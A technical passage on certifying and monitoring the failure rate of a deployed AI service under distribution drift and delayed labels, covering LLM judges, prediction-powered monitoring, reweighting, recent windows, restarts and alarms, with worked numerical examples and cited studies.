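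Sometimes the label exists only if the model took a certain action. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring and gives the case of labels withheld for instances that the model rejects. A refund assistant that wrongly approves a claim may be found out later, but a wrongly denied customer may simply leave. If 8 of the 20 failures are wrong approvals, the log contains only those 8. The operator can narrow the definition and certify "wrong approvals per request". To certify all errors, they must have people review a random sample of denials, or approve a few denied claims at random with a known probability. (Such actions can also change later requests, which a later section covers.)

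### Late labels

The proof remains valid when labels arrive late, provided the operator waits for them before computing the certificate. Let the record F(i) contain the eventual outcome of request i, even if the operator learns it weeks later. The supermartingale then follows the order of the requests, and the operator computes it with a delay. Because the bound holds at all times simultaneously, the operator can evaluate it today for the longest initial stretch of requests whose losses are all known. With audits, this means the results of every selected audit in that stretch must be available.

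Including newer requests as soon as their labels arrive can understate the risk, because failures often take longer to confirm than successes. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, an estimate from the available labels is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the selection depends on the model or the label. Suppose the failure rate was 0.2% for 8,000 requests and 2% for the latest 2,000, whose 40 failures are still in dispute. An operator who counts only the 16 confirmed failures in all 10,000 requests would publish a bound of 0.28%, but the running risk is 0.56%. A certificate for the first 8,000 requests alone would give a bound of 0.35%, which is valid for those requests.

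Another valid method is to count each missing label as a failure until it arrives, since extra failures only raise the bound. This works when few labels are missing. Five missing labels raise the usual bound of 0.33% to 0.39%, but 300 raise it to 4.1%. Including a deadline in the definition of failure, such as "a complaint upheld within 60 days", also helps because the loss is then always known after 60 days. However, the certificate doesn't reflect requests newer than that.

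A version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* tested intervals built from returned audits under several delay patterns, with 20 trials for each. Coverage exceeded the 90% target under every pattern. The median delay in reaching a decision was at most three rounds, but a pattern with occasional very long waits added 12 rounds at the 95th percentile. Twenty trials are weak evidence on coverage, since even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true coverage of 86%.

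### Judges with known error rates

An automated judge, usually a large language model (LLM), can score every request for a fraction of the cost of human review, but its scores alone can't support a certificate. Ao and colleagues prove that if the judge's bias is unrestricted, two situations can produce identical scores even though a different configuration is best in each. A method that never audits therefore picks the wrong configuration in at least one of the two situations with probability at least one half. The same reasoning applies to a failure rate.

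A common remedy is to measure the judge's errors on a human-labelled set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for sensitivity, the share of positives that the judge recognises, and specificity, the share of negatives that it recognises. Their intervals include the uncertainty of both datasets. For rare failures the correction is delicate. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. At a true failure rate of 0.2%, it flags 1.178% of requests, and the corrected estimate is

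(1.178% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.2%.

If the calibration set had put the false-flag rate at 1.1% instead of 1%, the answer would have been 0.09%.

Errors in the human labels add to this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured error rates then describe how often the judge disagrees with the annotator, rather than how often it is wrong. A further correction is possible if the annotator's own error rates are known and the judge's and annotator's mistakes are independent given the true label.

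### Prediction-powered monitoring

The method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need the judge's error rates at all. At each step, the monitor has a few requests with true labels and a larger number without. A second model supplies synthetic labels for both groups. For a number r that sets the reliance on this model, the estimated risk at that step is

r × (average synthetic loss on the unlabelled requests) + average of (true loss − r × synthetic loss) on the labelled ones.

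Both groups are random draws from the same distribution, so the two synthetic terms cancel on average, leaving the true risk. This works with any judge, however poor, as long as r depends only on earlier steps. If the judge is good, the differences on the labelled requests vary little, and most of the remaining randomness averages out over the larger group. The best r is the covariance of true and synthetic loss, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the synthetic loss, where n and N are the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled groups. Zhang and colleagues estimate this r from the previous 60 steps.

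The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step, usually with a total error probability of 25%. In an image test, noise gradually degraded the pictures given to a classifier, and the risk passed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with true labels alone raised one at about step 800. A method without any labels never raised one. When the classifier's own confidence replaced a second model, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790. In a question-answering test with a small language model, the prompts became harder at step 200 and the risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without. A stronger judge shortened the average time to alarm, from 509 steps with the weakest judge to 450 with GPT-4.1.

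The gains are modest, cutting detection delay by 12% to 20%, and would probably be smaller for a model that fails once in 500 requests. With the judge described above and r = 1, the estimate has more than five times the variance of one based on true labels alone, because false flags greatly outnumber failures. The best r, about 0.14, gives a variance only 13% lower than with true labels alone. The estimate also ranges from −r to 1 + r, and this wider range loosens the bound. Zhang and colleagues found that with an inaccurate judge, the version with a fixed r can do worse than labels alone.

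The inequality behind their lower bound is two-sided, so it also gives an upper bound for a certificate, but it needs at least one true label at each step. For streams labelled only at every k-th step, they need an extra assumption about a proxy's errors on the other steps. Random audits avoid this assumption, and the estimate for each request is the judge's score plus A_i/q_i times the difference between the true loss and that score, as in the corrected score of Ao and colleagues.

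In *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025) replace each missing label with a set of plausible labels and assume the worst one. For independent data, their upper bound adds the probability that the set misses the true label. A miss rate of 1% adds one percentage point, which is three times the whole bound in the operator's Monday notice.

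### Checking the *Drift-to-Action* certificate

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* uses sampled labels to decide whether a model may keep running. At each step, the controller draws requests uniformly from a window of 1,024, obtains their labels and computes the average loss plus a margin. If the total exceeds 20%, it hands requests to a fallback such as human review and schedules a rollback or retraining.

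In the paper, this was tested on three drifting image streams, with delta at 5% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. On slides from different hospitals, the deployed risk never exceeded 20% with the certificate, but it did at 7 steps for the same controller without the certificate and at 46 for a system that only raised alarms. In the same order, the counts were 1, 11 and 63 on pictures in different styles, and 0, 8 and 52 on artificially altered photographs. Adding the certificate raised operating costs by 26% to 32%.

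The bound's central idea is sound because the window's losses, once they exist, are a fixed list of numbers, and a uniform sample estimates their average without any assumption about drift. But that average is the actual error rate on past requests, so the certificate does not bound the expected risk on those requests or the risk on the next one.

The bound in the main-text theorem is supposed to hold at every step at once, but its margin divides delta only among possible sample sizes, not among steps. With eight labels per step, the chance of a false bound at one step could be as high as 0.047%, which adds up to 71% over 1,500 steps. The appendix and the algorithm fix this by giving step t the share 6 delta/(pi² t²), which makes the appendix proof work. The theorem also uses a window that ends at the present step. The valid window is the algorithm's, which ends 50 steps back, where the labels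 have arrived.

The paper's reported results are hard to reconcile with its stated settings, which request at most 64 labels at a time. With 64 labels, the corrected margin is 31 percentage points at the first step and 45 at step 1,000, so the certificate would exceed the 20% limit even if the audit found no errors. The controller would then always be in fallback, yet the paper reports unnecessary interventions at only 9% to 13% of the steps where the risk was already acceptable. Larger audits that reuse earlier labels would reduce the margin, but at step 1,000 an error-free audit would need about 370 labels to meet the limit, or about 270 with the paper's correction for sampling without replacement. The experiments may well show that the controller is useful, but they don't show that this bound, at these settings, is the reason.

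### Judges that drift

A judge calibrated at launch can lose agreement with human evaluation because the cases change, even if the judge itself does not. *PromptOps* calls this judge drift. Suppose a new topic appears and the judge from the earlier example now catches 50% of failures instead of 90%, while the true failure rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. The judge flags 1.196% of requests, and the old correction turns this into an estimate of 0.22%, which misses most of the increase. Similarly, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that estimates based on the deployed model's own confidence typically overstate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

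The judge can also change while the cases stay the same, such as when its provider updates the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) rescored about 1,500 chatbot replies and 1,500 summaries with a newer Gemini model. Most average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the original model a stricter prompt lowered the helpfulness score by 0.15 and the overall score for summaries by 0.23.

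To detect such changes, Li keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them regularly. Product drift can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every five requests, a sequential test detected the new Gemini version in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 requests, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

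Because the anchors never change, they can't show that the judge fails on a new topic. To detect that, the operator needs fresh human labels from a random sample of live requests. Prediction-powered estimates use such labels continually, so if the judge gets worse, the bound widens but stays valid. An operator who stops the human audits once the judge looks reliable loses this protection.

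## Reading the certificate after drift: past average, present risk and future risk

Suppose the audits are sound and the Monday notice is true, so the running risk over 10,000 requests is at most 0.33%. Without an assumption about drift, the notice supports several statements about those requests but none about request 10,001. A customer about to send that request will probably still read the notice as applying to it.

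### A past request picked at random

If we pick one of the 10,000 past requests uniformly at random, its expected conditional risk is the running risk, (1/t) Σ mu_i. The notice therefore means that such a request had, on average, at most a 0.33% chance of failing when it came in.

By Markov's inequality, this average limits how many requests were risky. If a share q of the requests each had a conditional risk above 1%, they would contribute more than q × 1% to the average. The average is at most 0.33%, so q is at most a third. In general, if the running risk is at most B, then at most a share B/c of past requests had a conditional risk of c or more. With B at 0.33%, at most 6.6% of requests had a conditional risk of 5% or more. These statements follow from the certificate by arithmetic, so the operator can make all of them at once without using any more of the error budget.

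Nothing stronger follows from the average alone, because 3,300 requests at 1% and 6,700 at zero also average 0.33%. The average also doesn't show when the risky requests came or who sent them. The conditional risks of the 10,000 requests add up to at most 33, so the last 1,000 could have averaged 3.3%, as could the requests from a group of customers who sent 10% of the total. If the certificate covers a posterior over several models, the average is over both models and requests. For the ten equally weighted templates from earlier, with their bound of 0.41%, one template could have a running risk of 4.1% if the other nine had zero risk.

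### Why no log can bound the risk of the next request

Let U be any upper bound on the current risk, mu_(t+1), computed from the record up to request t. Suppose U requires no assumption about drift, so that for every stream, U is at least mu_(t+1) with probability at least 95%.

In two streams, A and B, each of the first t requests fails with probability 0.1%. Request t+1 also fails with probability 0.1% in stream A, but in stream B a software update that cannot be predicted from the record makes it certain to fail. The record up to request t has the same distribution in both streams, so U does too. U has to equal 100% at least 95% of the time in stream B, and therefore also in stream A, where the risk is 0.1%.

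A longer log doesn't help, because the argument works for every t. A rule that ignores the log is valid if it reports 100% nineteen times out of twenty and 0% otherwise, and no valid rule can report a figure below 100% more than one time in twenty. Brock and Nagler (2026) make the same point in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* about training a model to predict the next observation. They call the task "hopeless without further assumptions" because the next distribution can be completely unrelated to the earlier ones.

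Even after a request has finished, we can learn little about its own risk because it has only one outcome. If it succeeded, a 95% upper bound based on that outcome alone can't be lower than 95%. For example, a request with a 90% risk succeeds one time in ten, so setting the bound below 90% after a success would make it wrong 10% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. The running risk is easier to bound because the chance errors of many requests largely cancel in the sum.

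### How a long good record hides a jump

An operator has logged 10,000 requests with 10 failures. With eta = 0.5, delta = 0.05 and one frozen model, the Catoni-type bound is 0.20%. Then the failure rate jumps from 0.1% to 2% and stays there. Assuming failures occur at exactly the expected rate, the table shows the certificate as new requests arrive, both for this operator and for a second one who had 100,000 earlier requests with 100 failures.

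| Requests since the jump | Certificate after 10,000 earlier requests | Certificate after 100,000 earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.16% |
| 5,000 | 0.98% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 1.37% | 0.35% |

If company policy is to intervene once the certificate passes 0.5%, the first operator acts after about 1,460 more requests and 29 more failures. The second operator's longer good record delays action on the same fault until after about 17,900 more requests and 358 more failures.

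Every number in the table is a true upper bound on the running risk. In fact, the certificate passes 0.5% well before the running risk does. If the conditional risk was r0 for t requests and is r1 from then on, the running risk reaches a level L after

t (L − r0) / (r1 − L)

further requests. In the example this is about 2,700 requests for the first operator and 26,700 for the second. The certificate gets there sooner because it includes a statistical margin.

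With a more severe fault, the certificate passes 0.5% sooner, but after almost as many failures. If the failure rate jumps to 10% instead of 2%, the first operator's certificate passes 0.5% after about 240 requests, 24 of which fail, and the second operator's after about 3,000 requests, 300 of which fail. The old successes offset the new failures, so the number of failures needed depends mainly on how long the log was when the fault began.

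Dilution also works in the other direction. Suppose the first 10,000 requests had a 2% failure rate, with 200 failures, and a repair then brought the rate down to 0.1%. The certificate stands at 2.6% on the day of the repair and needs about 56,700 more requests to fall below 0.5%. A reader who takes it for the current risk would reject a system that now works well. (Estimates from a recent window react faster in both directions, at the price of fewer data.)

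### Assuming a limit on drift

To say anything about the next request, the operator has to assume some connection between it and the past ones. One option is to assume that the risk can't have moved far from its past average. Learning theorists measure such movement by discrepancy, which Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, define as the largest difference in risk between two distributions over a class of models. Here, let dis be the largest gap, over all the models that the prior covers, between a model's running risk and its current risk. Then for every model, and so for every posterior,

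current risk ≤ running risk + dis.

If the certificate is 0.33% and dis is assumed to be at most 0.2 percentage points, the current risk is at most 0.53%. The operator can compute the certificate from the log but has to assume the limit on dis. For a single frozen model, dis is the change in that model's own risk, so this assumption covers most of what the reader wanted to know.

The definition allows risk to swing widely within the past, as long as the next period resembles the past average. Suppose a service fails on 0.1% of daytime requests and 1% of night-time requests, and a tenth of its requests come at night. Its running risk over complete weeks is 0.19%. If next week has the same pattern, a request picked at random from that week also has a 0.19% risk, and the drift term is zero. For a customer who writes at 3 a.m., the risk is 1%, so the drift term is 0.81 percentage points.

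Total variation is a cruder measure of drift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For losses between 0 and 1, the difference in risk between two distributions is at most their total variation distance, so

current risk ≤ running risk + average total variation distance between past requests and the next one.

The inequality holds for every model and every way of scoring failures, but it is rarely useful when failure rates are well below 1%. In the earlier example of a benign shift, the share of one class fell from 70% to 30% while the classifier kept working. The total variation distance is at least 40 percentage points, so the inequality gives a bound above 40% even though the risk hardly changed.

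We can't get the drift term from the log either. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) studies how to estimate the current distribution from independent samples whose source changes over time. The error is at most the sum of a statistical error and a drift error. Including older samples reduces the statistical error but can increase the drift error. With only one sample from each distribution, nobody can estimate the drift error from the data.

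Mazzetto nevertheless gives an algorithm that chooses how many past samples to use without knowing the drift, and does nearly as well as the best choice. This is consistent with the two-stream argument, because the bound on the algorithm's error still depends on the unknown drift. An operator could estimate the current failure rate well with such an algorithm. To publish an upper limit, the operator would still need a value for the drift from outside the log, such as a cap on how much the distribution can change per step.

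An issuer who borrows a drift assumption from learning theory should check what it measures. *Beyond Discrepancy* criticizes discrepancy for reacting to changes that don't affect which predictor is best. In one case it gives, the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed and only the noise in the outcomes grows. The discrepancy grows with the noise, even though the best predictor stays the same and a learner can safely use the whole history.

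A certificate should react to rising noise, even when no predictor can avoid the added error. In the paper's simulation, the noise variance at step t is 0.12 + 2.6(t/200)², which is also the best predictor's expected squared error. That error averages 0.98 over the first 199 steps but is 2.72 at step 200. Brock and Nagler note that the shift cancels if one compares each model's risk with that of the best model under the same distribution. An assumption that limits only this excess risk does not limit the failure rate itself, so it can't extend a certificate to later data.

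### Reweighting when only the mix of requests changes

Under covariate shift, the distribution of requests changes, but a request of a given kind is as likely to fail as before. The operator can then estimate the new risk from old failures by giving more weight to the kinds of request that have become more common.

Suppose 10% of requests are refund disputes, which fail with probability 1.1%, and the rest fail with probability 0.1%. The overall failure rate is 0.2%, and a log of 10,000 requests with 11 failed disputes and 9 other failures gives the familiar bound of 0.33%. After a botched product launch, half of all requests are disputes, and the failure rate is 0.6%. Disputes are now five times as common as before, and other requests 0.56 times. These two numbers are the density ratios. Weighting each old failure by its ratio gives

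(11 × 5 + 9 × 0.56) / 10,000 = 0.6%,

which is the new failure rate.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* builds a PAC-Bayes bound on this idea, with a neural network that learns the ratio. For t labelled requests, all drawn independently from the old mix, it states that with probability at least 1 − delta, for every posterior,

risk on the new mix ≤ reweighted observed loss + ratio bias + sqrt( (KL + ln(1/delta) + ln t + 2) / (2t − 1) ).

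This is the paper's fixed-time form. The operator can compute the first and third terms from the log. The ratio bias, which is the error caused by the learned ratio differing from the true one, doesn't shrink as the log grows.

The theorem requires the weighted loss to stay between 0 and 1. Density ratios average 1 over the old requests, so after any shift some of them exceed 1. If each failure has a loss of 1, the operator must therefore divide all the weights by the largest one and multiply the resulting bound by it. In the example the largest weight is 5, which raises the square-root margin for one frozen model from 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. With the same rescaling, the Catoni-type bound is much tighter, at 1.14% with eta = 0.5. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, from 10,000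 requests to about 3,600.

All this assumes the correct ratio. Suppose the operator believes that disputes make up 40% of the new requests instead of 50%. The weights become 4 and 0.67, and the reweighted failure rate is 0.5%, which is 0.1 points too low. The paper gives two limits on this bias:

- For losses up to 1, the bias is at most the average absolute error of the weights. In the example this is 20 percentage points, because the limit has to allow for failures that occur exactly where the weights are wrong.
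- The bias is also at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times the root-mean-square loss. For failures scored 0 or 1, the second factor is the square root of the old failure rate, so the limit is 1.5 points.

The second limit is much tighter for rare failures but still much larger than the actual bias. Both limits also depend on the true ratio, which the operator doesn't know. Unlabelled requests from the two periods help estimate it, and the network's training pushes the average weight towards 1 and the reweighted averages of some chosen features towards their new values. A ratio can satisfy these constraints and still be wrong about a feature that wasn't chosen.

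The method also needs every kind of new request to have had some chance of occurring before. If the company starts selling insurance, the operator can't estimate how often the model gets insurance questions wrong by reweighting old refund disputes. If the mix of requests was already drifting while the operator collected the log, each past request needs its own ratio instead of a single ratio between "old" and "new".

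### When the same request gets a different outcome

The failure probability of a given request can also change while the mix of requests stays the same. If a shop shortens its refund period, for example, answers that were right last week can become wrong. Because the mix hasn't changed, every density ratio is 1 and reweighting has no effect. The density-ratio paper reports one experiment in which the fixed-time bound covered the true risk less often than guaranteed. Coverage across data splits varied with the size of the label shift, which the paper's covariate-only ratio doesn't correct.

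Some bounds split the effect of a shift into a part that the operator can measure without labels and a part that they can't. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* adapts such a bound to dependent data. The idea is easiest to see for a task with two possible answers. Draw two models at random from the posterior. On any request, either both are wrong or exactly one is wrong or neither is, and exactly one is wrong precisely when they disagree. So

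average risk = ½ × (probability that they disagree) + (probability that both are wrong).

Applying this to the old and new distributions gives a bound of the form

new risk ≤ observed old loss + complexity term + ½ × (change in disagreement) + (change in joint error),

where both changes are absolute values. The operator can estimate the change in disagreement by running the models on new requests, before any outcome is known. The change in joint error needs labels from the new distribution.

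If disagreement rises from 2% to 6%, it adds 2 percentage points to the bound. But after the refund policy changes, all the models may keep giving the old answer. Disagreement then doesn't rise, and the whole increase in risk falls into the joint-error term. With a single frozen model, disagreement is always zero, so the joint-error term equals the full change in risk. Disagreement is an easy warning sign to monitor in a system that keeps several models, but low disagreement isn't evidence that the risk has stayed low.

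### An experiment with both kinds of shift

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests certified systems under each kind of shift. Each system answers a request if its confidence score exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. The certificate is meant to ensure that at least 90% of the answers given are correct. The shift experiments used five models trained on CLINC, a dataset for recognising what a user wants, which includes out-of-scope requests that fit none of the known categories. Each model was tested 30 times, with different calibration and deployment data each time.

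For the first kind of shift, the researchers changed the share of out-of-scope requests. When that share reached 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under a threshold certified on the old mix were correct, below the required 90%. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised the share of correct answers to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of the answers were correct.

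The estimated version is closer to what an operator could do in practice, because the exact ratios require knowing the true share of out-of-scope requests. It recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but still missed the certified target, so an operator who published the 90% figure after such a correction would have made a false claim.

For the second kind of shift, the researchers kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. At 5%, recertifying with fresh labels from the new distribution restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the procedure produced no certificate in any repetition. This is reasonable, because a system whose confident answers are often wrong may have no threshold that meets the target.

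Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time, with a correction for the repeated checks. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. An increase of 2.5 points is hard to detect when the permitted error rate is as high as 10%. The monitor would detect a jump from 0.1% to 2% sooner. Still, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the old certificate applies to current requests.

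### What "anytime" means for a calibration certificate

In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) certify ways of using extra computation on each question, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common one. An analyst can try many combinations of prompt, number of samples and voting rule on a calibration set, stop whenever the results look good, and certify the chosen combination.

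"Anytime" refers to the number of calibration examples the analyst has examined, not to how long the system has been in use. The proof uses the kl inequality and assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Li and Long state that after a shift, the guarantee applies to the calibration distribution, not the shifted one.

Their results show how far the error rate on different data can exceed the certificate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4.1 mini with a vote over five samples made 26 errors on 659 calibration problems, a rate of 3.9%. The certificate was 10.9%, and the error rate on separate GSM8K test problems was also 3.9%. On MATH-500, a harder set, the same model and voting method got 29.6% of the test problems wrong, with a prompt and length limit adapted to that set. A tutoring service that certified the model on grade-school problems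 and then attracted older students could see an error rate nearly three times its certificate, even though the certificate was true of the problems it covered.

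## Windows, restarts and alarms

The running certificate averages over every request since launch, so a long history dilutes recent failures. An operator can average over fewer requests to track recent performance more closely, but the smaller sample increases statistical uncertainty. Alarms are instead meant to show that the risk has risen above a limit.

### Averaging over a recent window

Fix a window length w before seeing the outcomes. The supermartingale argument can start at request t − w + 1 just as well as at request 1, and it then bounds the average conditional risk of the last w requests. To say something about the next request, assume that the conditional risk rises by at most gamma from one request to the next. The next request's risk is then at most gamma above that of the latest request, at most 2 gamma above that of the one before, and so on up to w gamma. These gaps average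 gamma(w + 1)/2, so

current risk ≤ average risk over the window + gamma(w + 1)/2.

A longer window reduces the statistical margin but increases this drift allowance. For one planned look, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2w)). Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the best length,

w = ( sqrt(ln(1/delta)/2) / gamma )^(2/3),

at which the statistical margin is about twice the drift allowance.

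Suppose the risk can rise by at most one percentage point over 10,000 requests, so gamma is 0.0001 points per request. With delta at 5%, the best window is about 11,400 requests, which gives a margin of 1.14 points and an allowance of 0.57 points. For rare failures, the Catoni-type bound has a much smaller margin, so a shorter window is better. The table assumes an observed failure rate of 0.2% in every window, one frozen model and eta = 1.

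| Window (failures) | Drift allowance | Bound on next request, Hoeffding | Bound on next request, Catoni-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (2) | 0.05 points | 4.12% | 0.84% |
| 2,500 (5) | 0.13 points | 2.77% | 0.63% |
| 5,000 (10) | 0.25 points | 2.18% | 0.66% |
| 10,000 (20) | 0.50 points | 1.92% | 0.86% |
| 20,000 (40) | 1.00 points | 2.07% | 1.34% |

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) gets the same two-thirds power when choosing a window for a system that assigns requests to language models, with total drift divided by the number of periods in place of gamma. If labels arrive late and the window ends d requests before the present, the operator has to add another d × gamma.

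All of this depends on gamma, which is an assumption. Even if the risk has moved slowly so far, it could jump at the next request. Allowing for a jump from 0.1% to 2% between two requests would require a gamma of 1.9 percentage points. The best window would then be 16 requests long, and the margin and allowance would total 47 points. Assuming a small gamma may be reasonable when the mix of customers shifts slowly, but it is hard to defend across a software release.

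Failure counts in the log can sometimes rule out a value of gamma, though. With gamma at 0.0001 points, the average risks of two neighbouring windows of 2,500 requests differ by at most 0.25 points. If the first window has 5 failures and the second has 50, an upper bound for the first is 0.51% and a lower bound for the second is 1.10%. These bounds are 0.59 points apart, so the assumed gamma is wrong at 90% confidence.

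### Restarting the certificate

A restart drops the whole old log at once, which suits a known event such as a release or a repair. At every later time, the certificate bounds the average risk since the restart.

Each restart adds another certificate that could be false, so the operator has to divide the allowed error probability, delta, among the certificates. One rule gives the k-th certificate the share delta/(k(k + 1)). Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares never total more than delta, however many restarts follow. The operator may look at the log before deciding to restart because, conditional on the record at that moment, the new supermartingale starts at 1 and Ville's inequality limits the new certificate's chance of ever failing to its share.

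The rule also works for a weekly series of windows. For a window with 5 failures in 2,500 requests, the bound on the window's average is 0.51% for a single look. The bound rises to 0.75% if the operator divides the budget equally over 52 planned weeks, and to 1.00% in week 52 under the open-ended rule. Halving the share each week would give a much looser bound, because the ln(1/delta) term would reach 39 nats in week 52 instead of 10.9. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in a simulation that intervals built with halving don't shrink as data accumulate.

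Splitting the budget over looks is wasteful when one time-uniform bound could cover them all. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), which monitored mortgage models, compared the two approaches in simulations. After 240 monthly looks, a time-uniform confidence sequence was 27% to 34% narrower than intervals that split the budget by the same k(k + 1) rule. It therefore makes sense to split the budget only across real restarts.

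Restarting also lets an operator use the old log to choose the new prior, because the bound of Chugg and colleagues then treats that log as earlier data. For example, an operator who used the old log to choose one of 100 templates can give that template half of the new prior's probability, which reduces the penalty for keeping it from 4.6 nats to 0.7.

### Choosing the start after seeing the data

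If an operator looks back over the log and picks the most favourable start, the certificate must account for every start that was available, which makes its bound looser.

In the earlier repair example, the first 10,000 requests had 200 failures, and the failure rate after the repair was 0.1%. The table shows how many more requests it takes for the certificate to fall below 0.5%, assuming eta = 0.5 and failures at exactly the expected rate.

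| Rule | Share for the start at the repair | Further requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | none | 56,700 |
| Restart at the moment of the repair | delta/6 | 3,300 |
| Best start in hindsight, one candidate every 1,000 requests | delta/132 | 5,400 |
| Best start in hindsight, every request a candidate | about delta/100 million | 14,600 |

An analysis can easily go wrong by treating a start chosen from the data as fixed. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out this mistake in the original analysis of Bifet and Gavaldà's adaptive-window algorithm, which divides delta by the current window length as if the data did not determine that length. A Hoeffding bound that holds for all candidate segments at once corrects this. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) also takes a union bound over the candidate windows.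 Its algorithm lengthens the window until the estimates from two successive lengths differ by more than a threshold, which indicates sizeable drift.

A valid search over start dates can still mislead if the operator always publishes the lowest bound. Suppose the failure rate was 0.1% for 10,000 requests and has been 2% for the latest 1,000. With one candidate start every 1,000 requests, the bound since launch is 0.43% and the bound since the jump is 4.5%. Both are valid for the periods they cover, but the lower one hides the jump. A published bound should come with its start date, and the rule for choosing that date should not favour low bounds.

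### Upper bounds for safety, lower bounds for harm

An upper bound below a limit supports the claim that the average risk is acceptable. To claim that it is too high, the operator needs a lower bound above the limit. The supermartingale for this is the mirror image of the Catoni-type one. It starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by

exp(eta f_i) / (1 + (exp(eta) − 1) mu_i).

The same steps as before give, at all times and under any drift,

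running risk ≥ ( exp( (eta S_t − KL − ln(1/delta)) / t ) − 1 ) / ( exp(eta) − 1 ).

For 20 failures in 10,000 requests, with eta = 0.5 and one frozen model, the lower bound is 0.11% and the upper bound is 0.33%. These bounds support a claim of safety if the limit is 0.5%, a claim of harm if it is 0.1%, and neither if it is 0.2%.

An alarm goes off when the lower bound passes the limit. If the risk stays within the limit, the alarm is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of ever going off. A broken alarm that never goes off also meets this guarantee, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of low risk. Even a working alarm takes time to detect a risk above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3% and the service fails at twice that rate from the first day. If failures occur at exactly the expected rate, the lower bound doesn't pass 0.3% until about request 2,800, after 17 failures. Until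 then, only the upper bound could provide evidence of safety, and it stays above 0.6%.

Operators check alarms continually, so the lower bound must also be time-uniform. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a lower bound based on the normal approximation, with a permitted error rate of 10%. Its error rate stayed within that limit at any single sample size but soon exceeded it under continual checking.

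### Two versions of "within the limit"

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the hypothesis that the running risk never exceeds the model's original risk by more than a set tolerance. The original risk is also unknown, so they estimate an upper bound on it from held-out data, add the tolerance, and compare the sum with the lower bound on the running risk. Each bound uses part of the error budget. An operator with a fixed limit on the running risk, such as 0.5%, doesn't need the bound on the original risk.

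*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that the conditional risk of every request is at most the limit. This is a stricter standard, because a bad week can violate it even if the average risk since launch remains low. An alarm indicates that at least one request had a risk above the limit, but not that the average did.

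Their test uses betting, although betting can fail to bound a drifting average. Each request again multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + s_i(f_i − m), but m is now the limit and the stake s_i lies between 0 and 1/m. The expected factor, given the past, is 1 + s_i(mu_i − m). If every mu_i is at most m, the expected factor is never above 1, whatever the stakes, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If only the average has to stay below m, some mu_i may be larger than m, and a bettor could stake heavily on those requests, so the 5% bound can fail.

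Suppose the limit is 0.3%, and the conditional risk is zero for 5,000 requests and 1% afterwards. A bettor who stakes nothing before the change and 2.34 after it multiplies the wealth by 3.33 at each failure and by 0.993 at each success. The wealth typically reaches 20, which triggers the alarm, about 590 requests after the change. The alarm is correct about the individual requests, whose conditional risk now exceeds the limit. But the running risk is only 0.11%, so it would be a false alarm under the hypothesis of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same limit.

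Timans and colleagues also explain why their test can't certify safety under drift. With independent data from one fixed distribution, an operator can reverse the bet and stake on low losses. A large wealth then shows that the risk is below the limit, and it stays there because the risk never changes. Under drift, a large wealth from the reversed bet would show only that some past request had a risk below the limit.

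### Stakes and late changes

The bettor in this example knew when to start betting. If it had bet the same stake from the first request, the 5,000 clean requests would have reduced its log-wealth by 35 nats, and the alarm would have come about 7,500 requests after the change instead of 590. Timans and colleagues derive the general result that, with a constant stake, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the change.

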